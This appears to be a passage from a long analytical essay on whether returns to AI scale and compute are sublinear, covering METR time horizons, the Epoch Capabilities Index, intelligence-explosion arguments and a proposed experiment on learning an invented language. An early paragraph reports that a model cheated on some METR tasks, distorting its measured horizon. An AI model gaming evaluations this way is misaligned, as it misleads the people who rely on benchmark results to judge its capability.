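The estimates get much less certain as tasks get longer. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, its horizon was about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

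Cheating makes the problem worse. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, but few people can spend weeks on a task to establish how long it takes.

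For an elasticity, the growth rate of the time horizons matters more than their length. If every horizon were double its true length, the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. Systematic errors could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, and the trend would be biased if they had.

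The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed.

Equal multiples of human time also don't always represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, so some of the rapid growth since then came from moving through this easier range. That can't explain the growth in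 2026, when leading models' horizons were already well above 30 minutes.

Progress may be slower on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. A constant gap wouldn't affect the elasticity, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. If so, the elasticity is lower for ordinary research work than for METR's self-contained tasks.

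### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can only distinguish between models in the middle of its range, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a number for capability, and each benchmark a number for difficulty and another for how quickly scores rise with capability. A model's expected score is an S-shaped function of its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, much as in Frank's model of children's vocabulary. The fit covers about 200 models and 40 benchmarks and puts all the models on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

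Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *AI software progress* put GPT-6 Astra at the top in September 2026, with a score of 166. The frontier therefore gained 20 points in about 14 months, then 16 in the next 13.

Growth since 2024 has been much faster than before. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three (the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests). The best fit used separate trends for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with only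 five attempts at each and no outside tools. Companies can check answers automatically in mathematics and programming, which makes both well suited to reinforcement learning.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. In this account, each company sped up once, when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic and judged that AI's help with research likely caused much of it, though without decisive evidence. Both explanations involve a growing input, reinforcement learning in the first and research labour in the second.

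The index can't provide an elasticity because, like IQ, it has no true zero. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so we can't tell from a curve's shape whether progress is exponential. Time horizons do have a true zero, but Lewis's objection still applies because they measure how long a task takes people, not how capable a model has to be to do it.

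### Dividing one growth rate by another

When both the input and the output grow exponentially, the elasticity is

log(yearly growth in time horizon) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute).

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If horizons double every seven months, they grow 3.3-fold a year, and the elasticity of horizons with respect to compute is log 3.3 ÷ log 10, or about 0.5. If they double every four months, they grow eightfold a year and the elasticity is about 0.9. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it is 1.0. Horizons grow exponentially in all three cases, but returns to compute are clearly sublinear in the first and linear in the last.

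Estimates of how fast effective compute grows differ far more than this. As described earlier, at the start of 2025 training compute was growing about fourfold a year and algorithms were improving about threefold, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold. Ho and colleagues used their index and found faster algorithmic improvement, with the training compute needed for a given capability falling about sixfold a year. Some analyses of benchmark scores imply a fall of 16- to 26-fold a year in parts of the range. Those figures are probably too high, because later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, trained on their questions, or given extra training in reasoning.

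Training compute may also have grown more slowly than outsiders assumed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an older and less capable model. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent growth in capability than compute had. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high.

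The table shows the elasticity for several combinations. Each column is a different estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 7 months | 4.3 months (since 2023) | 3.6 months (latest) | 2.9 months (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (algorithms 6, compute flat) | 0.66 | 1.08 | 1.29 | 1.59 |
| 10-fold | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 12-fold (algorithms 3, compute 4) | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.15 |
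| 24-fold (algorithms 6, compute 4) | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 80-fold (algorithms 20, compute 4) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

With Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure, the exponent at the latest doubling time is 0.73 if training compute still grows fourfold a year and 1.29 if it has stopped growing. These values fall on either side of 1, so we can't tell from the table whether returns are sublinear. But the table does show that a tenfold yearly rise in task length doesn't require very steep returns, unless effective compute has grown much more slowly than any of these estimates.

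The elasticity for compute also differs from the elasticity for size. A compute-optimal model with twice the parameters trains on twice the text, which takes four times the compute. An elasticity of 0.5 for compute therefore corresponds to an elasticity of 1 for size, but part of the gain from doubling the size comes from the extra text.

Effective compute also omits some inputs. Reasoning models use far more compute to answer each question than earlier models did, and companies have more researchers, more money and more help from AI. If these inputs also lengthened the time horizon, the returns to effective compute alone are lower than the table shows.

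### What changed in the models

Data on pre-training, the first stage of training, can help separate these inputs. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

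During the slow period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to 214 minutes with GPT-5, a 61-fold increase. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of its own code, and the way the models divide text into tokens changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

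Kaplan's essay includes a comparison that doesn't depend on the timing. It uses Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher, and o3 gained a further 6.5 points with almost no change in loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

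Much of the steepest rise in capability came from teaching models to use what they had already learned and from letting them reason for longer, so it is weak evidence about the returns to model size. Similarly, in the translation experiments described earlier, reinforcement learning greatly improved small models' use of a dictionary without adding parameters. Pre-training has also improved quickly since early 2026, so the later part of the rise may depend more on larger or better pre-trained models. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the recent fall in loss came from model size, training text or algorithms.

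### An input defined by its results

A deeper problem with effective compute is that it is partly defined by the capability it is supposed to explain. Researchers can count the operations in a training run, but they can't count algorithmic progress directly. As Epoch AI explains, they define it by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same capability.

To see why this matters, suppose that

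time horizon = constant × (training compute × algorithmic gain)^s,

where s is the elasticity. If horizons grow tenfold a year and training compute grows fourfold, we need to know s before we can convert the rest of the growth into an equivalent amount of compute.

| Assumed elasticity, s | Horizon growth from compute | Horizon growth from algorithms | Algorithmic gain as equivalent compute | Growth in effective compute |
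|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.5-fold | 6.6-fold | 540-fold | 2,150-fold |

All three rows fit the same history exactly. In each row, dividing the growth of the horizon by the growth of effective compute just gives back the elasticity we assumed.

Ho and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by measuring algorithmic gains on their index and estimating the effect of compute separately, from differences in compute between models. But algorithms that cut the compute needed on these benchmarks to a sixth could save much more or much less on long tasks. Compute and algorithms also improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate statistically.

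The value of an algorithm can also depend on the amount of compute. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which switching to the Transformer was equivalent to using about six times as much compute for training runs of 10^15 operations, and 28 times as much at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which the Transformer was introduced gives a factor of about 91. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore comes from greater compute, since the same idea would have helped much less in small models.

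Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this distorts companies' own measurements only slightly. Companies probably compare new methods with ones from a few months earlier, at roughly their current scale, and compute doesn't grow enough in that time to change an algorithm's value much. The distortion is larger in comparisons across a decade, and Davidson urges companies to publish the data that would show how large it is.

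In November 2025, Parker Whitfill and colleagues treated algorithmic progress as a result of spending on compute, since researchers need compute to test ideas. Because time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, they concluded that growth in the time horizon should be proportional to growth in compute. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would take twice as long to double. They described the experimental evidence for this as limited.

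On that assumption, we can leave algorithms out of the input. With compute growing fourfold a year, a seven-month doubling time gives an elasticity of 0.86, and a 3.6-month one gives 1.67. These are returns to a company's whole investment in compute, including the discoveries it pays for, not returns to making one model larger with the same methods. This is consistent with the claims in Kaplan's essay that algorithms have contributed more than the compute in any one training run, and that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for finding them.

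### Do the gains eventually run out?

The growth rates above are averages, so they can't rule out returns that diminish as models improve. Gundlach and colleagues expect diminishing returns to erase most of a richer company's lead. Companies with small budgets also benefit from better algorithms and cheaper hardware.

Whether this happens depends on how we measure the difference. Suppose both companies start with a removable loss of 0.2 per token, and the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year while the other's grows threefold. With the Chinchilla exponents, halving the removable loss takes about 90 times the compute.

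| Years | Leader's removable loss | Other company's removable loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 6.4 |
| 15 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 16 |

The difference in loss grows at first and then shrinks, as Gundlach and colleagues predict, but the ratio keeps rising. A small gain in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes, so the leader might handle tasks 16 times as long by year 15, even though the losses are nearly equal. The returns would still be severely sublinear, because the leader would have used about 70 million times as much effective compute.

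The argument also assumes a fixed kind of training text, but reasoning models improved a great deal without lowering their loss on that text. This is more an objection to using loss as the measure than evidence that the leader will stay ahead, because competitors can copy the methods used to build reasoning models.

A forum argument from 2026 is that returns diminish in a different way, with intelligence rising as the logarithm of compute, at roughly 50 IQ points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the compute adds 15 points, or one standard deviation. A person at 130 would have four times the effective compute of a person at 100, and going from 130 to 160 would take another fourfold increase, so each extra point would require more additional compute than the last.

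The main objection is that the design of IQ tests produces the shape of this curve. Test designers scale IQs to form a bell curve. An underlying ability, such as the number of problems a person can solve in an hour, may be heavily skewed, with a few people far ahead of everyone else. If its logarithm follows a bell curve, IQ will track that logarithm. If the ability itself follows a bell curve instead, IQ will rise linearly with it. A logarithmic relationship between IQ and compute could therefore come from how test scores are converted to IQs, so it doesn't show that compute is becoming less useful.

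The IQ scale also can't extend to AI. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the rule adds 69 IQ points annually, so a model that began at 100 would reach 238 in two years, more than nine standard deviations above average. No test could check such a score, because there has never been anyone that far above average to compare it with.

Even if the rule were right and IQ were logarithmic in compute, that wouldn't be enough to determine whether returns are sublinear or steep. If every 15 IQ points doubled the length of task a person could complete, task length would grow in direct proportion to compute, an elasticity of 1. If every 15 points multiplied task length by 1.4 instead, the elasticity would be about 0.5.

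The rule does allow a rough calculation for language learning. The assumptions used earlier for brain size imply that a person with 15 more IQ points learns a second language about 12% faster. If those points take a doubling of compute, the elasticity of learning speed with respect to compute is log 1.12 ÷ log 2, or about 0.16. The returns would be linear only if 15 IQ points took 12% more compute, so they would still be sublinear even if the assumed doubling were badly wrong.

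## Does what holds for language learning hold for other tasks?

What holds for language learning holds only for tasks with the same limits. Fluency has a ceiling, and somebody has to supply the vocabulary, so extra intelligence soon stops helping a language learner. Mathematics is different, because the axioms already contain everything a proof needs and the difficulty is in finding the proof. In 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that neither people nor the previous generation of models had been able to solve.

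### What limits a task

| Limit | Examples | Likely returns to intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling | Fluency | Steep at first, then zero |
| Information | Vocabulary, field experiments | Positive until the learner wastes no information, then zero |
| Search | Proofs, chess | Small for extra computing power, possibly steep for better judgement |
| Rivals | Markets, persuasion | Steep when rivals are close, small for a learner far ahead |

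A ceiling on performance produces the S-shaped curve from the first section. Once a learner understands everything it hears and makes no mistakes, more intelligence can't make it more fluent.

When information is the limit, intelligence helps a learner choose what to find out. Suppose a biologist has 1,000 possible causes of a plant disease, and only one is right. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment can rule out half of the remaining causes, ten are enough. Good judgement therefore cuts the number of experiments by a factor of 50, but nobody can reliably find the cause in five, and each experiment may take a growing season. A language learner has less to gain from clever questions, because knowing the Welsh for "milk" barely helps them guess the Welsh for "spoon".

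For many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead also takes exponentially more measurements, according to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements ten times as precise extend the forecast by 6.6 days, and another tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days.

In a search, the learner has all the information from the start but faces a vast number of possibilities. Suppose each step of a proof offers ten options. With a trillion attempts, a computer can try every proof of 12 steps, and ten times the computing power adds only one step. But a mathematician whose judgement narrows the options to three could reach 25 steps with the same number of attempts. Without that judgement, 25 steps would take ten trillion times as many attempts.

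Small advantages over rivals add up. A trader with a 52% chance of winning each of many equal bets has a 66% chance of winning most of 101 bets and a 90% chance of winning most of 1,001. But if every trader improved equally, nobody would gain an edge.

Language learning falls mostly under the first two limits, and it doesn't require beating a rival. Learning the grammar involves some search, since the learner has to find the rules behind the sentences it hears, and greater intelligence might help most there. But nearly all of what a speaker knows about a language, measured in bits, is vocabulary.

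### The case for diminishing returns

Most of the general debate is about AI that designs better AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even better machine, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified an assumption behind this argument, the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

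Chalmers thought that rejecting this thesis might be the most promising way to resist Good's conclusion. If a 10% improvement in one generation led to 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would level off only about 21% above its starting point. If every generation instead improved by 10%, intelligence would grow nearly elevenfold in 25 generations.

These percentages require a scale with a true zero, and intelligence doesn't have an agreed one. If machines improve by 10% each generation on one scale, they gain the same amount each generation on the logarithm of that scale, so their percentage gains shrink. The same machines could therefore satisfy the thesis on one scale and violate it on the other. But the choice of scale doesn't affect whether intelligence eventually stops growing. As Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, if a quantity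 grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess as evidence in a series for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which includes *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the points in their games. Felten's chart shows the ratings of chess programs rising in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten argued that if designing machines is like chess, the intelligence of self-improving machines would grow barely faster than linearly.

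Some readers objected that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the historical rate that Felten gives, 50 points a year, multiplies the odds by 1.33 each year. Measured in odds, progress was exponential. Felten agreed that both scales give the same predictions but defended Elo as the natural choice, because chess officials use it to sort players into classes 200 points wide. Forethought considers the odds more fundamental.

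Elo has no true zero, so an elasticity has to use the odds of winning, which grew 33% a year. Felten estimates that computing power grew 60% a year, which gives an elasticity of log 1.33 ÷ log 1.6, or about 0.6. If better algorithms were worth another 60% a year, the elasticity would fall to about 0.3. Returns in chess were therefore sublinear whether measured in Elo or in odds, and the odds grew exponentially only because the inputs grew exponentially at a faster rate.

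Felten's conclusion about self-improvement is less secure, because it assumes that returns are logarithmic. If the rate of improvement grew as the square root of intelligence, which is also sublinear, intelligence would grow as the square of time, much faster than linear growth. It would be 100 times higher after ten times as long.

Chess skill also has a ceiling. Felten estimated that a program choosing the wrong move 1% of the time would play about half its games perfectly. It would then score at least a quarter of the points against a perfect opponent, which puts it within about 200 Elo points of perfection. In 2018 Felten thought the best programs were only 100 to 200 points below the highest possible rating, so their progress would soon have to stop, however it was measured.

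Similar patterns appear in other tasks. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in hardware produced linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Those comparisons also depend on the scale used to measure performance.

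Noah Smith suggests that people may already be near the maximum at a few skills, including finding patterns in sparse data, judgement and communicating in language. He writes in Noahpinion that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but like a fairly smart ordinary person when recommending films. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many real-world tasks have a minimum error rate that nobody can beat, and that trained people are already close to it. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform such people at forecasting events like elections. Forecasting may be a poor example, since Smith lists it among the skills at which AI has become much better.

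Whether a system is near the maximum also depends on whether we measure accuracy or errors, as with the invented translators in the first section. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* notes that many AI systems, such as those for recognising faces, are measured by error rate. Chollet's comparison of intelligence with the roundness of a ball has the same weakness. Smith describes the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chip factories. If they were the size of Germany, they would have no bump higher than a millimetre. Hardly any other company can make them, so the last small improvements in smoothness are extremely valuable.

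Language learning is a counterexample to part of Smith's suggestion because, by the earlier estimates, a perfect learner could acquire an adult's vocabulary from a thirtieth to a third of the speech people hear. Smith also suggests that AI may discover regularities too complicated for any person to grasp or explain, which would raise the ceiling in other fields.

### The case against

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. With an average below one, it would have died out. He argues that self-improvement has a similar threshold. If each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, improvements soon die out, but if each improvement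 makes possible another at least as large, they continue.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns to intelligence could continue is human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as going from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last. Evolution also kept enlarging the brain, even though the brain now uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra brain tissue had stopped being useful, more efficient brains could have shrunk and saved energy.

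This is evidence against sharply diminishing returns in evolution, but we can't get an elasticity from it, because nobody has a scale for comparing the gain from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the gain from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. Yudkowsky also thinks that most of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from better brain design, so the fossils are weak evidence about the returns to size alone. Language may have been a one-time gain, because it let people build on each other's knowledge.

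Chess provides clearer evidence that design matters. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. That is an 18-fold improvement in the odds of winning, and it came entirely from better methods. Yudkowsky concludes from many such cases that no single law describes the returns to intelligence.

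Francois Chollet argued in an essay that intelligence depends on its environment and can't grow independently of it. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs some experience but denies that it must need a lot. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

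That example is much more convincing for search than for language. The rules of Go determine who wins, so AlphaGo Zero could generate its own experience, but a model wouldn't learn the Welsh word for "milk" by talking to itself for three days. Yudkowsky's general point still matters for language, because even if learning a language requires a minimum amount of exposure, current learners may use far more than the minimum.

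Yudkowsky also argues that the limited achievements of even the cleverest people don't show that superhuman intelligence would achieve little. People all have brains of similar size and design, so the differences between them can't show the limits of a very different kind of mind.

Even so, Yudkowsky doesn't assume that returns are linear. In the reply, he imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but don't have faster computers for their experiments, and guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold. That is a sublinear return, with an elasticity of about 0.57, but the speedup would still fit 50 years of research into one.

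Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that hard problems need not hold back a more intelligent AI, because an approximate answer is often good enough. The work needed to solve some problems exactly, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, grows so steeply with their size that a far more capable AI could apparently solve only slightly larger ones. But by 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

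Gwern adds that even a slight advantage can have large consequences. In 2016 the best chess program, Komodo, was rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. If we ignore draws, that gap implies that Komodo would beat Carlsen at his peak in about 94% of games but 99.8% of five-game matches. The odds for the same two players rise from about 16 to 1 in a game to about 500 to 1 in a match. Similarly, an investor who earns an extra 1% a year on $100 billion gains $1 billion annually.

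Animal brains also suggest that sublinear returns can have large effects. Gwern notes that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron seems to add less than the last, but people now control the planet. This is evidence against the claim that diminishing returns make greater intelligence unimportant, but it doesn't show that the returns are any steeper. A rival with equally good software could still cancel the advantage of greater intelligence.

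### AI and mathematics in 2026

In 2026, an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The conjecture was that the effect of a group of polynomials (formulas made by adding and multiplying variables and numbers) can be reversed by other polynomials if a certain test based on the group's rates of change always gives the same non-zero number. Noahpinion reports that Tao used AI to help understand the solution. AI also solved an important problem in quantum cryptography, and the best models can now solve many of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős almost easily.

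The Jacobian conjecture shows why progress on search can look abrupt. One counterexample was enough to disprove it, and checking a counterexample takes only algebra, but there are infinitely many candidates. The model needed no new measurements of the world to find one. Computers can also check many kinds of mathematical answer, so developers can give models as much practice as they can afford, which they can't do for facts that nobody has told the model.

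Some problems therefore went from unsolved to solved within one generation of models. This is strong evidence that people weren't near the limit in mathematics. The returns on each of these problems were steep in the sense that failure became success, but a smaller underlying improvement could have produced these jumps. In the earlier example, narrowing the options at each step from ten to three makes every proof of 13 to 25 steps feasible at once, although the maximum feasible length only doubles.

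We also can't convert the results into an elasticity with respect to model size. The models had better training and more computing power for each problem than earlier models, and some of the problems may have been only slightly too hard for those earlier models. To calculate an elasticity, we would need the share of problems solved by models that differ only in size.

### What self-improving software needs

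Whether AI can keep improving itself depends on the returns to research effort, which are quite different from learning speed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that do all the research on AI software while the amount of hardware stays fixed. It defines these returns as the number of times software doubles in performance when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

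Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Each time efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AIs, but the next doubling requires more papers. The number of papers needed triples each time in one case and rises by half in the other.

| Doubling of efficiency | AIs at work | Papers, if the number triples | Months | Papers, if it rises by half | Months |
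|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The returns to research effort are about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

This difference matters for Thorstad's argument. Thorstad notes that between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold while chip capacity kept doubling every two years. That is about 21 doublings, so each one took only about 14% more research than the last, compared with a threshold of 100% more in Forethought's model. These figures imply returns to research effort of about 5, even though ideas were getting harder to find. Forethought cites estimates of about 5 to 7 for computer hardware, but cautions that they may be too high.

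For software, the estimates are closer to the threshold. Forethought cites central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. Researchers made those gains while their computing power was growing, which let them run more and larger experiments. Forethought's best guess for fixed hardware is between 0.5 and 2, so progress could accelerate or slow down.

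According to Forethought's 2026 analysis, growth in capability is also limited by the time each cycle of improvement takes, for example to train the next model. Capability can't grow to infinity in a finite time unless those cycles keep getting shorter, approaching zero. The analysis also treats an elasticity measured over a limited range as only weak evidence about what happens later, since returns can rise or fall outside that range.

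A low elasticity in language learning therefore doesn't imply low returns to research effort. If those returns are 1.4, and developers use every efficiency gain to train larger models on the same amount of text, five doublings of research make the models 128 times larger. With an elasticity of 0.3, the larger models learn an unfamiliar language only about 4.3 times as fast. Software progress could be accelerating while learning speed improves slowly.

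Software can improve without any gain in learning speed. If a new AI learns Welsh no faster than the old one but costs half as much to run, a company can run twice as many copies for the same money. In Forethought's model, that is a full doubling.

The elasticity in language learning is more relevant to research that depends on new facts. An AI that studies the side effects of a drug can't deduce how thousands of patients will react, just as a model can't deduce the vocabulary of Klingon. If making the AI ten times larger only halves the number of patients it needs, the trial will still take a long time. But a researcher can choose which experiment to run next, so greater intelligence could reduce the data needed by much more than it does in learning arbitrary words.

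## Which measurements would tell the two apart?

The most direct test would be to teach one invented language to models that differ only in size and count the words each needs to reach the same level. Over a thousandfold range of sizes, the two views' predictions differ by a factor of more than 100. Nobody has run this experiment, and published experiments are too narrow to replace it.

### The central experiment

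1. After the models' training has ended, write a program that invents a language. Suppose it makes up 1,000 equally common words, each a random string of letters with one English meaning, and picks the grammar at random from a list of possible rules.
2. Choose models from one family, with 100 million to 100 billion parameters. They should share a design and the same earlier training, and divide text into tokens in the same way.
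3. Test every model before the lessons start. All of them should score close to zero, because a model that starts ahead will seem to learn faster.
4. Give every model identical lessons, consisting of sentences in the new language with English translations.
5. Test each model regularly on new sentences, and record how many words of the language it has read when it first gets 90% of the words right.
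6. Repeat the experiment with several invented languages, and with several training runs for each size.

Suppose the smallest model needs 10 million words, except in the last row, where it never reaches the target. These are the words of exposure that each size would need:

| Returns to size | 100 million parameters | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublinear, elasticity 0.3 throughout | 10 million | 5.0 million | 2.5 million | 1.3 million |
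| Sublinear, levelling off like the 2022 scaling law | 10 million | 2.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.4 million |
| Steep, elasticity 1 | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Threshold between 1 and 10 billion | Never | Never | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The two sublinear rows end in almost the same place, so researchers need measurements at the middle sizes to tell them apart. To show that a model never reaches the target, they would have to keep training it until its score stopped improving. They would also need several runs, because whether a particular model learns a rule can depend on chance.

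The vocabulary is small, and its words appear equally often, to keep the minimum exposure low. A learner with a perfect memory would meet nine-tenths of the 1,000 words within about 2,300 words of lessons, well below every figure in the table. If the vocabulary had 60,000 words, with frequencies as uneven as those of English, the minimum would be in the millions, and even steep returns would soon look sublinear.

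A second version of the lessons could make some words much rarer than others. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) found that larger models were better at learning facts that appeared rarely in their training text, but size made less difference for common facts. A test of mostly common words could therefore miss much of the benefit of size.

Larger models also learn more about other languages in training, which might help them even with invented words. *Learning to Learn a Language* suggests a way to remove this advantage, because its model had never processed human language. The study used only one model size, 300 million parameters. Researchers could train the same design at sizes from 10 million to 10 billion parameters, then measure how much Wikipedia text each model needs in its prompt to cut its uncertainty from 8 bits per byte, the level of random guessing, to 3.

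### Why the range matters

A narrow range of sizes can't distinguish returns that continue from returns that are about to run out. Compare a power law with an exponent of 0.57 and the 2022 scaling law, which levels off at 8.5 times the original learning speed:

| Relative size | Speed, power law | Speed, levelling-off law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 14 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 7.3 |

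Between size 1 and size 10, the two curves differ by at most about 21%, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide. At size 1,000, they differ sevenfold.

A wide range of model sizes also makes the estimate of elasticity more precise. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 and random variation shifts each measurement of exposure by about 20%. If one model is 4.5 times the size of the other, as in the widest comparison by Jeong and colleagues, the 95% interval runs from just below 0 to 0.64. If it is 1,000 times the size, the interval runs from 0.23 to 0.37.

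### Four further tests

Comparing models of equal size from successive generations would separate the effect of better methods from that of greater size. Suppose a company's 2026 model is ten times larger than its 2024 model and learns a new language ten times as fast. If the elasticity is 0.3, size accounts for only a doubling, so a 2026 model the size of the 2024 one should learn five times as fast as the 2024 one. If the elasticity is 1, size accounts for the whole gain, and the smaller 2026 model should learn no faster than the 2024 one.

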